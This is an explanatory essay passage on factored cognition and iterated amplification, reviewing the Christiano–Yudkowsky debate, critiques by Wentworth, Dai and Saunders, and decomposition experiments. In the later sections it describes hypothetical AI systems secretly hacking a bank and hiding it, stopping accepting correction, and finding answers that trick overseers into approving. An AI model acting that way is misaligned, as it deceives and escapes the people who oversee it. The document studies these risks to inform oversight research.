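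One worker can check a line of a derivation by knowing the rule it uses, and another can check the next line. Workers can also improve the lessons for those who come after them. Better lessons can save a lot of time, since students today learn in a few months what took mathematicians generations to discover. It's much less clear that better lessons can fit several years of study into a day. Besides correct derivations, a textbook requires someone to decide which result a reader needs first and which comparison would mislead.

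Christiano calls this a hard problem. He thinks concepts slightly too complicated for any one copy to understand are the most interesting obstruction to study, and that ordinary ways of organising people mostly don't deal with it. He tries to address it with designs that use shared memory and references. These let workers handle an object too large for one person to read, but they don't show how a worker would choose the right sentence about an idea the worker cannot understand.

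### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty with an example from engineering. He asked how a system of workers who know arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the end of their single day, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes. The method avoids writing out the full table of this information, the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million adjustable numbers.

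He chose Hessian-free optimisation because he knew of no everyday comparison for it that was good enough to use in an engineering design. People can understand a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubts that anyone who didn't understand calculus would come up with a similar comparison for this method.

Yudkowsky also rules out an easy way to succeed, which is for the group to run a powerful AI program by hand. People can carry out any computation by following simple rules on paper, so a large enough group could do this without understanding the program. The method the group produced would then come from the program, and the workers' good intentions would not constrain what the program did, which matters for the third premise.

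Christiano proposed settling the matter by experiment, though not with this example, because machine learning at the time was far from able to invent new algorithms. He thought researchers could find tasks that looked harder to him than Hessian-free optimisation, but he did not know which tasks Yudkowsky would accept as hard. He thought they disagreed about how far thinking can be broken into parts, and he hoped to find simple tasks on which their expectations differed.

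Christiano also answered a more general objection from Yudkowsky, who described a program that plays Go somewhat better when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Training a network to reproduce the longer runs would not take it past that point, since nothing in the process records who wins. Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than a person with unlimited time to think. He did not see this as a serious problem, because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each person has only a short time.

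That expectation is plausible for one person with a long life. People invented calculus, general relativity and Hessian-free optimisation, and Yudkowsky agrees that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. But for workers who start again every morning, the reply depends on the point that the textbook example puts in doubt. Christiano therefore has an answer to the hard case of missing knowledge of human values, but only a research plan for the case of ideas that take longer than a day to learn.

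Giving the workers more time or education would help, but it would make training data more expensive. Physicists with a month each would find both the textbook and the optimisation method much easier. In Yudkowsky's account, Christiano limited each worker to a day because nobody could collect enough examples of people working for a month.

### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician of the early twentieth century, produced nearly 3,900 results, many in flashes of insight he could not explain. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu asks whether a group that reasons in explicit steps could match him.

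Ramanujan famously solved a problem about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right, and the problem is to find n and x. Ramanujan immediately replied with a continued fraction, a fraction nested inside another without end, which gave the solutions for every such street. When a friend asked how he had done it, he said he knew as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one.

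HCH could certainly answer the question as asked. The condition on the house numbers simplifies to

x² = n(n + 1)/2

so Hugh could give each value of n from 50 to 500 to a different copy. Of the 451 copies, one would report a whole number for x. For n = 288, the right-hand side is 41,616, which is 204². The numbers on each side of house 204 add up to 20,706.

This search finds one street and nothing more. Ramanujan's answer covered all of them. With p = 2n + 1 and q = 2x, the equation becomes p² − 2q² = 1, and its solutions appear among the fractions one gets by cutting off the continued fraction for √2:

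√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)))

The successive fractions are 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. The last has p = 577 and q = 408, which gives n = 288 and x = 204. A copy who knew some algebra could follow each step, but someone first has to think of looking at √2.

Zhu makes the same distinction about Ramanujan's work in general. Explicit reasoning can verify the work, as later mathematicians have shown by proving nearly all of his claims, but Zhu sees no reason to think it could have produced them. He knows of no mathematician since who has reasoned in Ramanujan's style. This matters because Christiano hoped that HCH could examine any computation and gain at least as much knowledge as it contains. Those computations would have to include an AI theorem-prover that worked as Ramanujan did.

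One commenter thought that HCH might manage this by working out how the theorem-prover operates and then reasoning in the same way, but that this could take a huge amount of computation. The copies might first need a new theory for judging how likely unproved mathematical statements are to be true. If the work grew with the square of the number of steps in the program, a program of a million steps would take a trillion steps to understand. Another commenter suggested a weaker goal, in which HCH rejects any computation that it can't understand in a reasonable number of steps. That would be safer, but would give up some of the most capable programs.

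HCH could also use the theorem-prover's record. If thousands of its claims have turned out to be true, HCH can reasonably believe the next one without knowing where it came from. But the record would be a poor guide if the program gave true answers only until people trusted it.

HCH can still use human intuition. *Intuition*, an essay that discusses Shah's version of the Ramanujan argument, points out that HCH always contains a step that does not split further, in which a person looks at the answers to the subquestions and solves the problem. The person can use anything their brain does in that step. If Hugh were Ramanujan, every copy would have Ramanujan's intuition. But if Hugh lacks an intuition, any number of copies of him may not make up for it.

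### Wentworth's bureaucracy

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks everyday working life provides enough evidence against HCH, which he calls "The Infinite Bureaucracy". He presented the criticism as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions, harsher than his considered view.

In one of Wentworth's examples, a business owner who doesn't know the law writes a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know what the business needs. He expects that an owner who is also an expert on contracts would write a much better one than the two of them together. He has seen the same thing with product designers who can also write code. People have had good financial reasons to solve this problem of divided knowledge for centuries, and he knows of no general solution.

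A commenter who had worked on hardware projects expected such a project to collapse if a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced a team of ten engineers. All ten engineers had to keep explaining things to each other, because the best solution to a laser problem might be a different algorithm, or the discovery that the customer wanted something else. Someone who knew only about lasers would not have found that solution.

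Wentworth accepts that some work, such as assembly-line work, splits well. But he argues that using HCH to align AI requires nearly every subproblem to split well, since one that doesn't could spoil the result. In the six-level tree above, 111,111 people have to split a question. If only one question in 100,000 doesn't split well, and such questions occur at random, the tree has about a two-in-three chance of containing at least one. This estimate overstates the danger where several branches check the same point, but few discussions of HCH include that kind of checking.

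He also doubts that good intentions would prevent bad answers. A worker far down the tree might ignore the question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the report is persuasive, the next person passes it on. In a very large tree this could happen many times, and the messages that reach the top would be the ones people found hardest to resist passing on, whether or not they were true.

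Shah replies that HCH would differ from a real bureaucracy in several ways. Most employees have their own aims, while the copies would all be trying to do the task. Outsiders also impose rules on large organisations that they would not impose on HCH. And because every worker is the same model, designing a good way of working together does not take more effort as the number of workers grows. If a method takes a week to learn, a company of a thousand people needs a thousand person-weeks to adopt it, whereas a developer has to teach only one model.

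Wentworth accepts this last point, but replies that if HCH would work better than existing organisations because of a shared method, then proposals should describe that method in much more detail, and researchers should try out such methods on people now. Appealing to a shared method seems the best available response to his criticism, because it is something that companies cannot do and that a developer could test.

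The argument about shared aims is less settled. Wei Dai notes that economists explain much of the waste in organisations by their members' conflicting interests. He asks what would still limit HCH if it had no such conflict and unlimited free labour. Wentworth says that information would. He has worked at companies of about twenty people who mostly wanted the same thing and still had trouble coordinating.

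Another commenter supported him with a story from a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other, but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. This saved most of the negotiation. Nobody had been selfish before, but no one had known how much an outing was worth to someone else. Strong HCH might reduce this kind of trouble because copies could question each other directly, though they would still have to know whom to ask. Dai also suggests that free labour could make up for much of the effort spent on coordination.

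Wentworth is more hopeful about copies of himself than about the tree. He expects they would refuse to form a bureaucracy and would work in small teams, with an online forum and rewards for solved problems. He thinks a small team of them would do much better than he does alone, and better still if they could run experiments. So he accepts the first premise, that assistance improves answers, at least for small groups of able people who can talk to one another, but he doubts the second.

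Shah points out that a hundred rounds of iterated amplification, with two subquestions each, would approximate a group of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) workers, which could use strategies that no human organisation has been large enough to try. Wentworth replies that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend any idea by supposing that things change at some enormous size. Shah agrees that size is a reason for optimism only if larger groups already do at least slightly better than smaller ones when each person has, say, fifteen minutes.

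## Experiments in breaking questions into parts

Researchers can test factored cognition before anyone trains a model on it by having people play the part of the copies. Since 2018 they have tried it with people, language models (models trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next), and combinations of the two. The results are evidence about the first two premises, that assistance improves answers and that the improvement continues to a superhuman level.

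In these experiments, ten workers may do better than one only because they put in ten times the effort, so the fair comparison is with the same person or model given equal total time or computation on the whole question. Experimenters also tend to choose questions whose answers they already know, and success on those doesn't show that the method works on questions no expert can answer.

### Programming in relay

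From September to November 2018, the research organisation Ought had volunteers write programs in relay. The problems came from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles require some mathematics and working code. One puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, then handed both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The chain ended when a player found the right answer, which the website could confirm.

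Ought estimated that one of these players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem. The 103 volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. That averages 72 minutes a problem, which by Ought's estimate should have been enough for one person to solve many of them. But some chains got far more time than others, and only 25 had more than five players. Ought had no solo programmers for comparison, and concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient working in relay than alone.

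In the longest chain, 41 players spent nearly seven hours on one problem, but none of them found a mistake in a single line of code because ten minutes each was too short. One player remembered opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts and spending the whole turn reading it. Turns went best when someone had left a task that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Factored cognition depends on such tasks, but in the relay somebody first had to understand the problem well enough to see that it needed one.

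The relay was also a poor approximation of HCH, because every player could read the original problem and nobody could send out several subquestions at once and wait for the answers.

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought then turned from dividing up tasks to dividing up the checking of experts' work, using trees in which each person saw only one piece. Ought (2020) published an experiment in which an expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against each step. A judge saw a single step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence for it. At least four people judged each step, and the original claim passed only if every step did.

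| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Evidence helped the judges, but the extra level of the tree added almost nothing, since the last two rows come from 33 and 34 correct verdicts. A judge who rejected every claim would have been right about half the time. Judges with the deepest trees did better mainly because they accepted ten true claims and only one false one.

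Even these figures are generous, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data. The rule that gives 69 percent uses nearly the most sceptical judge of each step, and passes the step if that judge gave it at least a 23 percent chance. If the rule instead uses the judge a quarter of the way up from the most sceptical, with a pass mark of 50 percent, accuracy falls to 59 percent. The choice of judge mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

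Some errors came from the limit on context. One false claim was that a film's activists were in high school, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and did not fit into a 200-character rebuttal. In other reviews, the praise was clear from whole paragraphs of scene description, but there was no single sentence that a claim's author could quote as evidence.

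Ought's staff wrote the claims and had instructions to choose ones that suited a two-level tree. The judges in those trees also sometimes saw more text than the others did. The experiment had no group that read the whole argument for the same total time, so it can't show that step-by-step judging beats ordinary judging. The experts were also well able to answer the questions themselves, since the correct answers came from their reading of the review.

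### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI used a language model to build much larger trees. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, to summarise novels. The model could read only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and the books averaged more than 100,000 words, so a program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of consecutive summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. The program split the text by a fixed rule, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' algorithmic tasks a model had to learn how to split the questions.

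People trained the model by writing summaries for it to imitate and then choosing between pairs of its own summaries. They compared each summary only with the text the model had received. Higher in the tree, that text was a set of summaries, so people could judge the model's summary without reading the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that each judgement would have cost over fifty times as much if it came from someone who had read the whole book.

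For the final test, two paid readers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training, and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. A little over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 percent scored 5, and human summaries sometimes received these scores too. On average, the model's summaries still scored far below the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

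Whole-book summaries received lower ratings than any single step, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary. Some mistakes began at the lowest level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worry that the final summary could miss a love or resentment that an author builds gradually, because each detail may be too slight to include in a chapter summary.

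Summarising the summaries also lost facts. A separate model answering questions about the books scored 21.0 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers when it read the summaries one level below the top, and 18.5 when it read only the final summary. Some loss is natural because the final summary is shorter.

The results for the second premise are mixed. More training on the original passages also improved the summaries one level up, as iterated amplification requires. A model trained only on the opening part of each tree did about as well on whole books as one trained on every part. But training at higher levels was difficult, and the last round of training on full trees made the largest model worse.

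GPT-3 could not read a whole novel at once, so the group could not compare its method with summarizing the book undivided. Systems from other researchers did worse on a standard set of book summaries, but they used different and often much smaller models. With a model that can take in a whole novel, researchers could compare the two methods using equal computation. The people who trained the model could not check its answers, at least without reading the book, but the final raters could because they had more time.

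### Non-experts between a model and the experts

In the book experiment, people who know too little supervise the model, and people who know more grade the result. Cotra proposed a general version of this design in 2021, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model knows more about than ordinary participants do but less about than experts do. The participants must get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the work at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model, and doctors then check the advice.

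The participants may keep trying to improve the model until they believe it is reliable. If the experts disagree with them, the researchers change the method and start again. The aim is a method that works the first time, so that people can use it when no expert can grade the result.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). Participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. They had five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

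| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model, one attempt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| The model, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These results are good evidence for the first premise. On the exam questions, the people and the model were equally accurate alone and 18 points more accurate together. Extra computation probably does not explain the gain, because a conversation averaged only about 11 turns on the exam questions and 6 on the stories, while in the third row the model made twenty attempts and a second model picked the best.

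Splitting questions may explain part of the result. Participants found it useful to ask the model for definitions and single facts before asking the whole question. Some asked about each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation in between, so one reply couldn't influence the next. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and checked it against the text. But the experiment didn't compare a group told to split questions with a group told not to, so it can't separate the effect of splitting from that of cross-checking or the participants' own knowledge.

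Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no one supervising a superhuman system would have. This feedback may not have taught them much, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 percent on average between the first and second halves. They did not learn when to trust a result. When the combined vote was at maximum confidence, it was right 81 percent of the time on the exams and 88 percent on the stories. Some participants accepted false statements from the model because they sounded plausible.

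Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five people in each group because those two did too well without help, scoring 84 percent on the exams and 89 percent on the stories. This makes sense in a study of people who lack the model's knowledge, but a superhuman system would have to beat those two as well. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but if the two did not cheat, they beat even the combined votes of the assisted groups. The experts' estimated scores were higher still. Assistance greatly improved ordinary participants' scores, but did not raise them above what people can achieve alone.

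### Splitting against other uses of computation

Models can now split questions themselves. The strongest also write out long reasoning before they answer, so even one attempt involves many steps. In *Recursive Agentic Reasoning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how much further calls to such a model help. They tested three models on five sets of difficult questions, including expert-level academic questions and olympiad mathematics, in 14 combinations of model and question set.

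In the splitting method, the model lists subquestions, answers them one at a time while it can see its earlier answers, and combines the results. This is close to one level of amplification, with the model doing the person's part. The alternatives were to have the model revise its previous attempt, or to take the most common answer from five separate attempts.

| Method | Calls to the model per question | Average gain over one attempt | Combinations where accuracy fell |
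|---|---|---|---|
| Revising the last attempt | 2.23 | 2.18 points | 2 of 14 |
| Splitting into subquestions | 4.04 | 0.94 points | 3 of 14 |
| Five attempts and a vote | 4.85 | 5.98 points | None |

Splitting raised scores the least, although it needed nearly as many calls as voting. On MuSiQue, it added 0.5 and 0.9 points for two models and lowered the third model's score by 2.2. These results are especially surprising because one would expect splitting to work best on MuSiQue, whose makers built its questions by joining simpler ones together.

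Much of the advantage of voting comes from avoiding empty answers. The models often used up their whole allowance of computation on reasoning and returned nothing. On the academic questions, this happened in 51 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's single attempts. With five attempts, at least one is likely to finish, and an empty answer can't win the vote. Qwen3.6-plus never returned an empty answer, but voting still raised its score by about 2.5 points on average over four question sets, while splitting questions lowered it by about 0.4.

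Zhang and colleagues warn that the methods did not use equal computation, and they report no significance tests. One question set had only 200 questions, so each accuracy figure on it is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. The comparison is still the most direct evidence here on whether splitting questions beats other uses of the same model, and it favours the other uses. The models were instructed to split questions but not specially trained to do so. Other researchers have begun to train models on when to hand work to copies of themselves, and those models may split questions better. All the questions had answer keys, so the experiment does not test how well splitting works on questions that graders cannot judge.

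Voting also works only when separate attempts can give the same answer, as they can on a numerical problem. Five transit designs will all differ, so somebody has to recognise the best. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, measured how well models do this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, solved 67.0 percent of the tasks in one attempt. With eight attempts, it produced at least one correct repair for 79.0 percent. When models criticised the repairs and compared them in pairs to select one, they chose a correct repair for 76.4 percent of the tasks, most of the possible gain.

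The selection can work even if each comparison is only slightly better than a coin toss. If a comparison picks the better of two candidates with probability ½ + σ, then a majority of r independent comparisons picks the worse one with probability at most

e^(−2rσ²)

For another model, Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured σ at 0.04, and at 0.09 after the selector received more information about the software. If those values held for every pair, 937 comparisons would be enough to bring the chance of error below 5 percent in the first case, and 185 in the second. In practice, comparisons by one model tend to share the same mistakes, so repeating them helps less than these figures suggest. Repetition also can't help when every candidate is wrong, and more attempts don't help a model that never answers the undivided question correctly. Splitting would have to be shown to help on such questions.

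### How many steps help

A mathematical argument suggests why splitting can help a great deal and then stop helping. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat a question as a choice among N possible answers. A model can choose directly, or it can take n steps with m options each, where mⁿ = N. The estimated chances of error are

direct: c · D^(−1/d) · N^(2/d)

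in steps: c · D^(−1/d) · n · m^(2/d)

where D is the number of training examples, d measures how many independent ways the questions can vary, and c is a constant. The chance of error at each step grows with the number of options, and the chances add up over the steps. Splitting pays when the sum is smaller than the error of the single large choice. With 4,096 possible answers and d = 4, the parts that change are:

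| Steps | Options at each step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 17 |

The best number of options per step is e^(d/2), here about 7.4. With fewer options per step, the total error rises again. If there are only four possible answers, splitting the choice into two steps raises the relative error from 2 to 2.8.

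This may partly explain why the extra splitting gained so little in 2026. The models already reasoned in steps before answering, and may have gotten most of the benefit in a single attempt. The formula doesn't hold computation equal, though, since more steps take more computation. It also assumes that good steps exist and that the model has learned each of them from the same amount of data. Nadgir and colleagues describe one reasoner who works in small steps and can see all the earlier ones, unlike the film judges or a copy in HCH. Their result therefore does not settle whether many reasoners can share the work when none of them sees all of it.

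### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would begin with questions that a model almost never gets right, even when a perfect judge picks the best of many attempts. Researchers would then compare three ways of using the same amount of computation with that model: one long attempt, many attempts with selection, and a tree of copies that each see only a small part of the problem. If people take part, the amount of time they contribute must also be equal. The tree would have to clearly outperform both alternatives to show that dividing the work helps in a way that more work alone does not.

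The result would bear on the second premise only if the advantage also grew as the tree got deeper while each worker's share stayed the same size. Showing this would take far more data than anyone has collected. Ought would have needed about 2,200 arguments at each depth, instead of 49, to reliably distinguish 65 percent accuracy from 69 percent, or somewhat fewer if it used the same arguments at both depths. The researchers would also have to choose the rule for combining answers in advance.

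Grading is the hardest part, because the questions must be beyond the experts too. Some answers are hard to find but easy to confirm, such as a Lean proof of a statement that people have already checked, or a forecast that events will settle within a year. Researchers could withhold the check until the end and use it to score work that no expert could have done. Success would be strong evidence that the method works in those subjects, but weaker evidence that it works for questions like the transit design.

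A test that could count against factored cognition is harder to design, because supporters can reply that a far larger and better-practised group would have succeeded. Ought's relay players were new to the task, so their failures are weak evidence against that reply. For a failure to matter, supporters would have to say in advance how large a tree of sub-questions and how much practice should be enough, and what score would change their minds.

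## Whether combined assistants stay aligned and reliable

If a large tree of workers does beat every other use of the same effort, it could design a transit system that no worker in it could have designed, and perhaps that none of them understands. Under the third premise, such a tree is aligned if the person and every copy of the model are. Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that the tree's alignment does not follow automatically, because aligned parts can form a harmful system. They disagree about whether anyone can supply the extra condition that would make the premise true.

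### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky's objection uses a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows only English sits in a room and follows rules for writing symbols on paper. The rules are so detailed that the room gives sensible replies to questions in Chinese, although the person has no idea what the symbols mean. Yudkowsky holds that the room as a whole can understand Chinese. The person's lack of understanding then doesn't carry over to the whole, and he sees no reason to expect the alignment of a system's parts to carry over more reliably.

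In his view, people can act on their good intentions only as far as they understand what they are doing. Suppose someone hands the room a Chinese menu and asks what to order. The person inside may hate fish, but can't stop the room from ordering it without knowing which symbols mean fish.

Christiano once described the workers to Yudkowsky as people who live for a single day and pass around each other's phone numbers, without anyone knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". If such a group invented Hessian-free optimisation, no worker could tell whether the group was using it for good or harm. Letting the workers break the rules wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to break them.

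A large enough group might also end up searching for answers that its own workers approve of. If the search is much more capable than the workers, Yudkowsky expects it to find answers that trick them into approving. The problem with user satisfaction would then recur inside the tree, even though every worker means well.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano thinks misalignment arises when something in a system searches hard for outputs that do well by the wrong measure. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such search, combine them in a way that adds capability without creating one, and repeat. Nobody would then need to understand the whole tree, because nothing in it would push towards harm. He says he never argued that a system is aligned simply because its parts are.

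This supplies the extra condition that Yudkowsky asked for, but it assumes that a tree can become very capable without a dangerous search, and that workers can recognise the steps that would create one. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* gives an example of how easily workers might miss such a step. A worker asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions seem harmless, but the answer to the second is a plan optimised for a description that may be wrong.

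In the transit case, the description might leave out how much residents value quiet streets. The plan that scores best on that description could run trams past bedroom windows. It could also omit a public hearing, because residents' objections would lead to a lower-scoring plan. Christiano would rather have the worker ask, "Given that this is my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" The worker can then decide to check with the user.

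He conceded that workers would need more than good sense to avoid such mistakes. They would also need to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, and he expected success only because he expected researchers to make progress on a theory of this.

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best criticisms of his approach. One entrant, Eric Langlois, thought that workers would be tempted to ask what an action leads to, ask how good that outcome is, and repeat. This is a search, and it fails if a person misjudges some of the outcomes. Langlois doubted that anyone could write rules that would prevent it. In his reply, Christiano therefore replaces the third premise with a more believable one, but whether the new premise is true depends on a theory he did not yet have.

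### Corrigibility

Christiano wants to preserve corrigibility when assistants combine. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, he calls a system corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it does, and remain in control of it and their resources. Other researchers often use the word more narrowly, for a machine that lets people switch it off.

He thinks a system can learn this more easily than it can learn everything people value. A system needs to know very little about people to predict that they want it to stop when they press the off button. He also thinks it is easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to invent a good deception.

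Corrigibility might also keep small errors from building up. A system that simply pursues a slightly wrong idea of the city's interests will pass the error on to its successor. A corrigible system with the same wrong idea helps people correct it, because it can predict that they would want to. Christiano describes a "broad basin of attraction", in which systems that start close enough to corrigible become more so.

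The basin has to be wide compared with the errors that each round of training introduces, and nobody has measured either. An example with invented numbers shows why the width matters. Suppose each round adds one unit of error to a system's idea of what people want. Without correction, the error reaches 100 units after 100 rounds. If people and the system remove half of the existing error before each round, it levels off at 2 units. But if the system stops accepting correction once the error passes 1.6 units, the error is 1 after the first round, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third, and then grows by one unit every round.

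Christiano admits that some small changes to a system would take it out of the basin. Yudkowsky worries that a system could learn corrigibility from examples while it is weak, and then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the principle with much greater intelligence. He wants a principle simple enough that people can check it themselves. Christiano answers that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, so it would not be a rule for the system to reconsider. This works only if the workers can still apply corrigibility when they see only small pieces of a task.

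### What small tasks leave out

Wei Dai argues that combined assistants may not be able to stay aligned and reliable. He compares being helpful to translating. A good translator knows things about both languages that they can't state as rules and can use only by reading the whole sentence. If each of ten workers sees only one word, none of them can use that knowledge, and combining their reports won't recover it.

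Helping someone seems to need the same kind of knowledge. A helper pictures the person asking, works out what they meant, weighs the request against things they would object to, and tries to leave them in charge. If the system divides even the choice of subquestions among workers who see only fragments, Dai expects the workers to take words too literally. For example, someone who asks for the cheapest tram route may mean cheapest to build or cheapest to ride, and a worker who sees only those words may not notice both meanings.

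Christiano had already accepted that limiting workers to small tasks would leave the group without some skills. A group of such workers might know no French and could only suggest looking words up in a dictionary. He hoped the group could still learn to use outside sources safely, including human experts. Dai replied that consulting experts raises the same dilemma. A long exchange could mislead the expert and teach the group something corrupted, while a short one would leave out much of what the expert knows.

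The two also meant different things by corrigibility. Dai asked about an AI that secretly hacks into a bank after someone tells it to make money, because it doesn't know the person would object. Christiano considers this incompetence. He would call the AI incorrigible if it hid the hack because it expected the person to stop it. He hopes to rule out that kind of evasion first, then make the AI more competent through further amplification.

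Christiano gave Dai half of the prize money and elsewhere called Dai's argument reasonable but not decisive. The distinction between evasion and incompetence answers the objection that small tasks turn a system against its user. But the system may still misunderstand people badly for many rounds, and Dai doubted that most people would call it aligned.

### How much each worker should see

Another prizewinner, William Saunders, pointed out that people were discussing two different schemes under one name:

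| | High-bandwidth oversight | Low-bandwidth oversight |
|---|---|---|
| What a worker sees | Whatever they can read in 15 minutes to a day | One short input from a fixed, limited set |
| Main advantage | Workers can use common sense and unstated knowledge | Researchers can look for inputs that mislead workers |
| Main drawback | A long input may contain something that misleads a worker | Workers lose knowledge that they can apply only to a whole task |

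Low-bandwidth oversight severely limits how much each worker can read. Christiano felt fairly safe with about 10⁸ possible inputs and quite unsafe with 10³⁰. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ inputs would allow two-word phrases, and 10³⁰ would allow phrases of about seven words. Workers can pass longer material to each other, but only without reading it.

A worker who responds to so few inputs could in principle be replaced by a table that lists every response. Saunders uses this as a test. If a task can't be done with any number of these tables, low-bandwidth oversight can't do it either. He concludes that people would have to work out explicit methods of reasoning for the AI to learn, so the AI would no longer learn to reason from people in the ordinary sense.

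Christiano thinks that more can be done with small inputs than it seems. He played three rounds of a game in which two players argue about what a picture shows, in front of a judge who can't see it. A player might say that the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and then that two lines meet at a 60-degree angle. If the players still disagree about a single pixel, the judge can look at that pixel. He thought the honest player could win quite easily. Three informal rounds are little evidence, but they suggest that some judgements that seem to require the whole picture can be made from very small pieces of it.

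Saunders warns against assuming that one scheme has the advantages of both. Iterated amplification seems plausible because workers who see a lot of information can use common sense, but Christiano's hopes for protecting workers from misleading inputs mostly depend on their seeing very little.

### How errors add up

Workers who all mean well will still make mistakes. Suppose a question needs five subanswers, each of them right 99 percent of the time, and one wrong subanswer spoils the result. If the errors are independent, all five are right with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent. Each further level multiplies the number of answers that have to be right by five:

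| Levels | Lowest-level answers | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95% |
| 2 | 25 | 78% |
| 3 | 125 | 28% |

The same arithmetic applies to systems that connect several AI models. *The Hidden Cost of Agentic Failure*, an opinion article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, claims that improving individual models does very little for the whole system once errors spread unchecked. That claim is too strong for a shallow tree. If the workers above were right 99.9 percent of the time, accuracy after three levels would rise from 28 to 88 percent. But accuracy after five levels would be only 4 percent, so a deep tree needs some way to correct errors.

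The obvious remedy is to put each question to three copies and take the majority answer. If each copy errs 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03 percent. Voting on all 125 of the lowest-level answers would raise the accuracy of the final answer from 28 to about 96 percent, at three times the cost for those answers.

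Copies of one model are unlikely to err independently, because they learned from the same data in the same way. Suppose that all the copies share half of their errors. Voting then reduces the error rate only to about 0.51 percent, and the final answer is right 53 percent of the time. Asking a thousand copies instead of three would barely improve either figure.

*A note on the probability of at least k successes*, a paper on the mathematics of correlated votes and components, points out that correlation can make a system more reliable as well as less. If the five subanswers tended to go wrong on the same occasions, more than 95 percent of questions would get all five right. A tree therefore needs copies that make different mistakes when they answer the same question, but it does no harm if errors on different subquestions coincide.

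Some experiments in breaking up questions suggest that copies of a model share mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a vote among five attempts by Qwen3.6-plus raised accuracy by only about 2.5 points on average. If the attempts had made independent errors, voting would have raised accuracy by more than that from any starting accuracy between about 53 and 97 percent. The model therefore probably repeated many of its errors, although starting accuracies outside that range on some question sets could also explain part of the small gain.

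People who rely on the same model may share its mistakes. On Bowman and colleagues' exam questions, people using a model were 75.4 percent accurate, and combining four people's votes raised this only to 78.0 percent. If their errors had been independent, even three voters would have reached 85 percent. On the story questions, voting raised accuracy from 76.8 to 86.0 percent, close to what three voters with independent errors would reach. Participants could check those answers against the text, which may have made them less dependent on the model.

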